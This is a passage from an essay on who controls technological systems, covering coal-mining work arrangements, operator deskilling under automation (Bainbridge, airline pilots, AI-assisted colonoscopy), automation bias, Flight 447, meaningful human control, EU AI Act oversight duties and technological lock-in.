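Melman's remark fits another of Winner's cases more closely. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed new machines for moulding iron at his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting a union of skilled moulders and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers ran the new machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone. McCormick had used a machine to take control from particular people who opposed him, and he accepted a less efficient factory to do it. The case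 also poses a problem for Ellul's view that the more efficient method determines the choice.

Each large grower bought a tomato harvester to cut his own costs, and the combined effect drove other growers out of the tomato business. The large growers ended up with more control over the supply of tomatoes, but unlike McCormick, they hadn't set out to take control from anyone. Melman was right that some people gain control, but they need not intend to take it from others.

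Some small growers might have survived under a different arrangement, such as buying machines jointly, as farmers in many countries do, although Winner's figures can't show whether this would have been enough. The pickers' jobs would have been harder to save. The machine saved money largely because it did their work, so any owner, including a cooperative or a socialist state, would have needed far fewer of them. A fairer arrangement could have given them compensation or a share in the machine, but it couldn't have kept 32,000 people in the industry and also made full use of the harvester.

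### Two ways to work the same coal

A better test of Melman's view would keep the machines the same and change only the arrangement. The Tavistock Institute's researchers came close to this in British coal mines. Before mechanisation, miners worked at the coal face in small groups, using the "hand-got" method. Each group had its own leadership, and its members had strong ties and gained experience of the whole job. The longwall method replaced these groups with 40 to 50 men, spread along one long face and across three shifts. Each man had a specific task, and none could see the whole operation.

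Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the results in 1951. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, their article examined how mechanisation broke up the social life of the workers it should have benefited. Absence and health problems increased, and morale and productivity fell. This seems to support Ellul, since the miners lost their say over the work when a more powerful technique arrived.

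But some miners worked longwall faces in a different way. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from two chapters of their 1963 book, compares two longwall faces in neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On each face, the men had to complete a cycle of tasks every 24 hours. The first shift cut under the coal and broke it loose, the second shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Any work that one shift left undone held up the next.

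The "conventional" face divided its men into 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they didn't much mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who earned by the ton, didn't worry much about whether their roof supports got in the way of the men who moved the conveyor. On the "composite" face, all the men formed a single group and shared one wage equally. They moved between tasks and shifts on a rota they had drawn up themselves.

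| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Working time spent on extra tasks, such as clearing up after other groups | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
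| Shifts missed, for all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The composite face produced about 50 per cent more per man than the conventional one, but part of this difference came from its thicker coal and fewer haulage problems. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency: 4.5 tons per man for the conventional face and 5.6 tons for the composite one. Relative to these estimates, the composite face's output was about a fifth higher.

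The composite face also lost far fewer shifts to absence than the conventional face, and Trist and colleagues have a plausible explanation. When the roof was bad or the floor uneven, one or two groups on the conventional face bore all the strain and could get relief only by staying at home. On the composite face, the men could take turns in the worst places.

The officials' work changed as well. Settling the men's pay involved 170 items on the conventional face and only seven on the composite one. The deputies, who were the first-line supervisors, no longer had to argue over each extra job, and some felt at first that their own jobs had disappeared. One of the three overmen, who each ran a shift, was no longer needed. The colliery's manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

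The miners thus decided more of what happened at the face, and the officials decided less. But the manager kept control of what he most wanted, a regular supply of coal. By Chin and colleagues' definition he had more control than before, because the composite face ran for 65 weeks without missing a cut, whereas the conventional one had managed 12. So one group can gain control without taking it from another. The idea that control "passes" between people fits McCormick's factory well, but not this pit.

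The miners' control was also limited, because they could decide who took on extra work but not how much of it there was. Management planned for two such composite panels to produce half of the pit's coal with a fifth of its face workers. When the seam grew thinner, management had the men cut deeper to keep up production. By the end, each filler was handling 17.5 tons a shift, and more and more of it was stone, which earned no bonus.

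Trist and colleagues also compared the two composite panels with each other. The panels were side by side in the same pit, with the same technology and pay agreement and equally qualified men, but the teams had organised themselves differently. Men on the first panel mostly stuck to one task and one place, while men on the second changed tasks, shifts and workmates. The second team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 more tons a week. When conditions got worse, the number of single days off doubled on the first panel and hardly changed on the second.

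The longwall method didn't dictate how the men worked, since three teams in the same seam had organized the work in three different ways. How much the composite arrangement improved results is less certain. Trist and colleagues compared only one conventional face with one composite face, and they say that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the weakest composite ones. They trust the direction of the difference but not its size. The composite teams had also chosen their own members, who may have been unusually capable or gotten along unusually well.

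### What else could explain the gains

The industrial relations scholar John Kelly doubted that greater freedom raised output in cases like this. His doctoral thesis, *Job redesign* (1979), examines several theories that recommend giving workers more varied or more independent jobs, among them the Tavistock approach. These theories hold that better jobs motivate people from within, so workers and employers both benefit. Kelly attributes the improvements, for all but a minority of employees, to pay, control, better methods and the elimination of labour. He also thinks that redesign has much more in common with Taylor's system than its supporters admit, and that it can seriously harm workers through harder work and lost jobs.

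The coal study gives him some support. On the composite face, 42 per cent of a man's possible earnings depended on output. The conventional miners also had financial incentives, but each group's pay depended on its own task, so a cutterman could earn well on a night when his carelessness reduced the pit's output. The composite agreement rewarded the men for the result management wanted. Men who share one wage have a good reason to help each other even if they find the work no more interesting than before.

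Other parts of Kelly's explanation fit less well. The composite face had three more workers than the conventional one, so its higher output per man did not come from a smaller team, although it needed one fewer overman and never needed reinforcements. It did have a better method, since men who finished early went straight on to the next task and often got ahead of schedule. But this method required men with several skills and the freedom to move between jobs, so Kelly's "methods" and Trist's "self-regulation" are hard to tell apart here.

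Comparing the two composite panels helps a little, because both teams worked under the same pay agreement. The team with more rotation did 2 to 3 points better, whereas the gap between the conventional face and the composite one was 17 points. The two measures are not quite the same, but the contrast suggests that pay may explain much of the 17-point gap. Trist and colleagues could reply that a small difference is to be expected, because both panels already had the most important features of composite working. But pay can't explain why absence rose on one panel and stayed level on the other, and the rota is the more likely cause of that difference.

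Kelly explains why output rose, and he could be entirely right without changing the answer to the question of who controlled the work. A team that works harder for a shared bonus still decides who cuts and who fills. His critique is a stronger objection to the claim that everybody benefits. The 14 groups on the conventional face had each put pressure on the same budget, and the undermanager, the official in charge of the seam, worried about their power to bid up prices. A single agreement removed most of that pressure. The composite miners had more say over their working day but probably less chance to push up their pay bit by bit.

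### Redirecting a system from inside

The composite miners needed their employer's consent, and management and the union negotiated for a year before agreeing. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg is more interested in changes that users make without asking anyone. He shares the Marxist suspicion that a technology's design reflects the interests of the people who commissioned it, but he argues that no design fully determines what its users will do. People who join a technical system acquire new interests through it and learn how it works in practice, sometimes better than its managers do. They can push it in directions its designers never planned, which Feenberg calls democratic rationalisation. On his account, being inside a socio-technical system can give people a kind of control that outsiders don't have.

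His best-known example is Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that the French telephone administration began giving to subscribers in the early 1980s. The administration planned it as a source of information that subscribers would use to look up telephone numbers, check train times and consult databases. But users soon found that they could also send messages to one another, and anonymous conversation with strangers, much of it flirtatious, became one of the network's most popular uses.

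By Chin and colleagues' definition, this was a gain in control. The users had a goal that nobody had set for them, and they could achieve it reliably every evening. They also influenced the wider network, because other companies set up messaging services to meet the demand, and the network came to serve a purpose that was not in the original plan. Lee made a similar point about Facebook's teenage users but drew the opposite lesson.

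But the telephone administration had good reason to tolerate what its users were doing, because it charged for time on the line and profited when people chatted for hours. It also owned the network, and would have found it much easier to restrict messaging if messaging had cost it money. Minitel therefore shows that users can redirect a system when its owner also profits from the change. It doesn't show what happens when users and owner want opposite things, which was the Marxists' chief concern.

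The technology also helped, because a network that carries any text a person types is open to uses that nobody has thought of, whereas a tomato harvester does one job. Feenberg's claim is most convincing for open-ended technologies like the network. It also assumes that the people who want a change are users of the system, which the tomato pickers were not. Once the growers had bought the machines, most of the pickers were outside the system and could not redirect it from within. They had to rely on lawyers and on an argument about how a university should spend public money.

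### How much the arrangement decides

The miners' case is also evidence against one of Winner's more general conclusions. In the 1986 reprint of *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he writes that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place, until the original flexibility is gone for all practical purposes. But when Trist and colleagues found miners working similar longwall faces in another way, the conventional method was already the norm, and managers had come to accept its poor results as natural. The early choices had become a habit, which people could change without replacing the machinery.

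Winner's argument is stronger when the equipment favours one arrangement. He cites the historian David Noble's work on two kinds of automatic machine tool. In the record/playback system, a skilled machinist makes a part once while the machine records the movements, which it then repeats. In numerical control, a programmer writes the instructions, usually in an office. The two systems use similar electronic and mechanical components, but record/playback depends on the machinist's skill, while numerical control transfers much of that skill to staff closer to management. Workers can still bargain over pay and hours after a factory buys either system, but whoever chose it has already influenced how much managers need them.

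The same thing eventually happened in the coal mines. The miners' groups kept much of their independence through changes in pay systems and several new technologies, but lost it when full automation arrived, together with surveillance systems that let managers see how the men were working. Melman could fairly point out that managers chose to install the surveillance, so the miners lost control to other people, not to a machine. But the new equipment made the old arrangement much harder to defend, since managers had left decisions to the men at the coal face partly because nobody else could see what was happening there.

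The arrangement therefore matters most when the people in charge depend on the workers' cooperation. On the composite face, a team could have put the whole cycle behind schedule by choosing to slow down or to stop clearing up after itself, and the officials knew from the conventional faces how little they could do about it. The Californian pickers had similar power over the growers at harvest time, when the ripe fruit wouldn't keep, and they lost most of that power when a machine could bring in the crop without them.

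## How much control operators keep inside automated systems

The Californian tomato pickers had to leave the fields, but many other workers stay on to supervise the machines that took over their work. Pilots watch an autopilot fly, and control-room staff watch a chemical plant regulate itself. They can still step in, and their employers rely on them to do so when something goes wrong. Their control therefore depends on how well they perform in the few minutes when the machine fails or gives bad advice, and researchers can measure that performance.

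### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of the supervisor's position, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, often without much thought about whether a person can do it. The operator's job is then to check that the automatic equipment is working and to take over when it isn't.

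Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they no longer practise. Experienced operators move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so former experts who have spent years monitoring may perform like novices. They also have to understand the process well enough to invent a response to a fault that nobody foresaw, and people develop that understanding by running the plant. Finally, they need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but operators responding to an alarm have no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than ordinary running requires.

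Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody then has to notice when it fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

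Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought it might be good policy to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practise on a simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

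In Ashby's terms, automatic equipment responds to the disturbances its designers foresaw, and the operator has to respond to the others. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which extends Bainbridge's argument along these lines, argues that engineers often treat variability in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. But an operator's range of responses helps only if she can use it in time. Chin and colleagues count what a system will do rather than what it could do, so an operator with full authority to take over but no recent practice has less control than her formal role suggests.

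Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of novices, memory and attention, and she reported no experiment on how years of automation affect an expert.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In the simulator, they flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, with varying amounts of the automation switched off. The researchers recorded every time a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

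The pilots still handled the aircraft well. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) turned off. Yet the group made few serious errors when flying that way in the simulator. During the missed approach, they kept to the assigned speed less well with some of the automation on. They strayed from it in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and the automatic throttle, and in 2 of 32 when they used neither.

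The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking ahead. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon, which the flight computer had replaced, and when they had to do it, only one completed the procedure without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could still tune the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more errors.

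The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults and introduced some. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, or losing lift from its wings. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling such faults did no better than the rest.

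In these results, manual skills that pilots have once learned thoroughly seem to last better than Bainbridge expected, but the ability to navigate and diagnose faults is as fragile as she feared. The study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because nobody had tested them before they started using automation. It was also small, and the copilot, who was working for the researchers, withheld help that a real copilot would have offered.

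All 16 pilots had practised hand-flying extensively when they first trained. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut that training. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the first automated plants, where former manual operators monitored the machines, using skills that later generations would not have.

### Doctors with and without an AI assistant

A more recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyse the live video and mark suspicious areas on the screen.

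Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the system was active on some days and inactive on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

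Before they began using AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and were less focused without them.

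The decline in detection has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first, so both the patients and the doctors' workload changed. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start, perhaps only because an unusually good spell had ended. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

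A later Norwegian trial produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

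| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the system was removed than before it was introduced. The researchers had hoped that the inexperienced doctors would keep their gains, but once the figures were adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were back roughly where they had started. Their result is weak evidence because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did over a thousand, so their result is more informative. The doctors in this trial estimated the size of polyps by eye, whereas the Polish researchers counted growths they classified as adenomas.

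Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if people look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it has gone for good. But a system can break down on any day, and later recovery would do little for a patient whose doctor is still used to its help when that happens.

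The Norwegian trial also makes older summaries out of date. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, had found direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. The two studies contradict each other and include only 32 doctors in total, so they don't settle whether using AI destroys medical skill, but we can no longer confidently say that it does.

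There is less evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start, the generation Bainbridge's argument gives most reason to worry about. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with an AI system and some without. The AI-trained doctors later did better on quality measures. With so few doctors and no random assignment, the difference could easily be due to which doctors were in each group.

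### When a warning adds control

The same Norwegian trial contains a clear case of automation increasing an operator's control. With the system switched on, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in about 76 more patients per thousand. The system improved the sensing part of the doctors' control loop and left them to decide and intervene. Similarly, ground-proximity warnings in aircraft alert the crew when they are getting too close to the ground, and the crew then have to climb.

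Automation that acts for the operator can also help. Bainbridge reports a simulator study in which pilots controlled a single task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot when they had to manage a whole cockpit. She concluded that this help is best used when workload is high. An autopilot that takes over the steering, for example, can free a pilot to deal with a failing engine.

How much control a warning adds depends on the operator's goal. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, about 69 per cent of them with AI assistance. Doctors found an adenoma in 29.5 per cent of examinations with AI and 27.3 per cent without. The extra finds were mainly very small growths, and doctors found advanced adenomas equally often with and without AI. The system therefore gave more control to a doctor who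 wants to find every growth, but the gain is probably smaller for one who wants to prevent cancer.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on what the doctor using it is compared with. In the Polish clinics, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, an apparent benefit of about three percentage points. But the same doctors had found one in 28.4 per cent before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the value of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at working without it. Pooled results from 20 earlier trials showed a gain of about eight points, but Pedersen and colleagues cite later studies of everyday practice that found no effect among experienced doctors, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to what they will gain today.

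### Following advice and rejecting it

A supervisor who can overrule a machine's advice has more control over the outcome only if she can tell when to overrule it. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 cases correctly, and a doctor working alone gets 80 right. If she accepts all its advice, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own opinion whenever they disagree, she gets 80. To do better than the machine, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. If she corrects six of its ten errors and wrongly overrules it four times, she gets 92 right.

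People often accept bad advice from automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the system failed to flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the best controlled tests of this bias, a randomised trial with 44 doctors trained in AI. According to its registered design, *Trust or Verify?*, the doctors received advice from ChatGPT-4o and could also use conventional diagnostic resources. Half received error-free recommendations and averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy. The other half received flawed ones and averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.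 The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group given flawed advice, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group.

Both groups had advice, so the trial shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better without any. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but by Bainbridge's reasoning, a doctor who rarely encounters mistakes is less likely to look for them.

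*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) helps fill the gap, since some of its participants had no AI to consult. Across five experiments, participants who could get AI advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out. Rewarding accuracy made people seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they still hardly ever said that they didn't know. Current AI systems usually give more reliable advice, which limits what the experiments show about everyday use.

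The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, can be more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification by themselves before seeing a recommendation. The advice led members of the public to switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience seem to have protected them against bad advice without making them readier to take good advice.

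These findings conflict less than they seem to. The cadets had committed to an answer before the machine offered one, whereas someone who consults an AI system first may never form an opinion to defend. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also used different people and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants checking an AI system's suggestions left more errors uncorrected when correcting them took extra effort. The people who design the screen and set the workload therefore influence how much control the operator has, much as the miners' pay agreement influenced how they worked.

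### Flight 447 and the question of blame

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The New Atlantis, reviewing Nicholas Carr's book on automation, *The Glass Cage*, recounts that ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The first officer at the controls pulled back on the stick, which made the aircraft climb and lose speed, and he kept pulling while the stall warning sounded. French investigators concluded that the crew had suffered "a total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

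The crew had to take over suddenly, as Bainbridge described, at night and at high altitude, in an aircraft that had been flying normally a moment earlier. The loss of reliable airspeed readings had also switched off the automatic protection that normally stops an A330 from stalling. Later in the fall, the measured speed dropped so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot switched off.

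The crash is one of the main cases in the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails and so protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Pilots, software, manufacturers and airlines share control of a modern flight, but the public and the law still hold the pilot responsible first. Carr similarly argues that we can't just blame "human error" for such crashes, because years of monitoring have worn down the skills that pilots suddenly need.

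The first officer of flight 447 had control in the sense that the aircraft responded to his stick, and lowering the nose early on would probably have saved it. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's simulator did this when they faced a similar fault, but they were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and half of them still set off the warning repeatedly. So the first officer made a real mistake, but of a kind that the arrangement made more likely. Elish's argument is most convincing as a claim about how people divide the blame, which need not match how much each person could have done.

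She studied a few well-known accidents in depth, so she can't say how often operators take more blame than they deserve. The investigators did not blame the crew alone, and also discussed the cockpit's signals and the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Air France knew about the danger from earlier cases of icing and had started replacing the type of sensor that failed, but had not done so on this aircraft in time.

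### Tracking and tracing

If a person at the controls can have so little control, we need another way to decide whether people control an automated system. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that humans can control a system even when nobody is steering it, if it meets two conditions.

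The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including its human members, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A car that brakes for a child but not for a blowing plastic bag tracks its passengers' reasons in this respect, even if no passenger saw the child, while a car that brakes for both or for neither does not.

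The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one human who designed or operated the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

These conditions explain what is wrong with using an operator as a moral crumple zone. Suppose a company puts a guard in front of 40 video screens and gives him a button to stop an autonomous security robot if it is about to hurt someone. The company can then say that a human is in control. But if he can't watch 40 screens, the system won't respond to his reasons for stopping the robot. And if nobody has explained to him how the robot behaves, the outcome can't be traced to him in the required sense. Lee had asked how a human could restrain an autonomous weapon if a machine effectively controls that human, and by these conditions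 the human couldn't.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A delivery company may want its vehicles to arrive as early as possible, while pedestrians want them to go slowly. A system could track the company's reasons perfectly and ignore the pedestrians'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the *relevant* moral reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons, and whose, are relevant. The tracing condition doesn't resolve this, because it is a way to identify who can answer for an outcome and offers little guidance on whose goals the system should have served.

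### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess whether a person can repay a loan. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

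The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

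When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and border control.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending law has postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

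Article 14 is unusual among laws on technology because it names automation bias. But being aware of the bias does little to prevent it, since the 44 doctors had been trained in AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. The experiments better support changing the conditions in which people work, for example by rewarding accuracy or making errors easy to correct. Article 14 allows such measures but doesn't require them.

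The list also includes nothing about practice. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meeting this requirement could involve regular work without the machine, but the Act doesn't specify this. A hospital could meet every item on the list and still leave its AI system switched on for every colonoscopy. Its doctors would be free to switch the system off whenever they distrusted it, but would get no practice at finding adenomas without it.

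## Whether people can leave or reverse a technological system

A doctor who distrusts her hospital's AI system can switch it off before the next patient comes in. A system is harder to leave when its value to each user depends on how many other people use it. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that earlier adoption makes switching to an alternative unattractive for each user acting alone. Hodder's villagers were stuck partly because their houses kept needing repairs, but lock-in can happen even when nothing wears out.

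### How free choices can close an exit

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how lock-in can arise. To illustrate his model with numbers, suppose people choose one after another, in random order, between two new technologies, A and B. Half prefer A by 2 units of value, and half prefer B by 2 units. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person, perhaps because more shops can repair it.

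Someone who prefers B will choose it unless A is too far ahead. If A leads by 20 adopters, its extra users are worth 20 × 0.1 = 2 units, which exactly cancels her preference, and we assume she still chooses B. If A leads by 21, the extra users are worth 2.1 units and she chooses A. Everyone after her also chooses A, so the lead can only grow.

Until then, A's lead rises by one whenever someone who prefers A arrives and falls by one whenever someone who prefers B does, like a running count of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, one side is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 tosses. One technology therefore always takes over, and the order in which the first few hundred people arrive decides which. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur concluded that the overall result can be inefficient even if everyone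 chooses rationally. Lock-in comes sooner if people look ahead, because someone who expects A to win has a reason to adopt it early.

Railways are one example. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use it. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives the example of Facebook beating Myspace and adds that the winner need not be the best.

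However, chance matters less in this model than the story suggests. If 52 of every 100 arrivals prefer B, A still wins about one time in six, but if 55 do, A wins only about one time in seventy. Chance matters more when people care less about the technology itself. If each person's preference is worth only 0.5 units, a lead of 6 is enough for lock-in, and A wins nearly one time in four even though 55 per cent of people prefer B.

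A worse technology can also win without chance events. In another of Arthur's examples, everybody has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everybody else. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34.

This waste also creates an opportunity for profit. A company that owned B could pay the first user 6 units to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on. After twenty users, B would be as good as A and need no more subsidy, at a total cost of 63 units. So the model is most worrying when nobody owns the better technology, nobody can raise the money, or nobody knows yet that it is better.

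### The evidence from typewriters

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed the layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the metal arms of their typewriter from jamming. Schools then taught touch-typing on it, offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout with the most common letters on the middle row. David cited US Navy experiments which found that switching to Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, employers had passed up a very profitable change for decades. IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Arthur wrote his 1983 paper, also describes QWERTY as inefficient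 but dominant.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the Navy's report on Dvorak's keyboard. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the keyboard for an average of 83 hours, and their speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had an average of 158 hours of further training on QWERTY and went from 29 to 37. But the report didn't explain how the Navy had chosen the typists, and it calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which made the QWERTY group's progress look smaller. The Navy's leading expert on such studies was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result.

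Liebowitz and Margolis preferred a 1956 study that Earle Strong carried out for the US government. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists given the same amount of practice. Strong concluded that retraining would not pay. His study was also small, and supporters of Dvorak's layout have accused him of bias. In the laboratory studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak's advantage is at most a few per cent.

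If an alternative layout's true advantage over QWERTY is 5 per cent and retraining takes 100 hours, a clerk who types for 1,000 hours a year recovers the time in about two years. Someone who types for 250 hours a year needs about eight. Most people who stay with QWERTY therefore have a sensible reason. Today a computer user can change layouts in the settings menu without buying anything, but few do.

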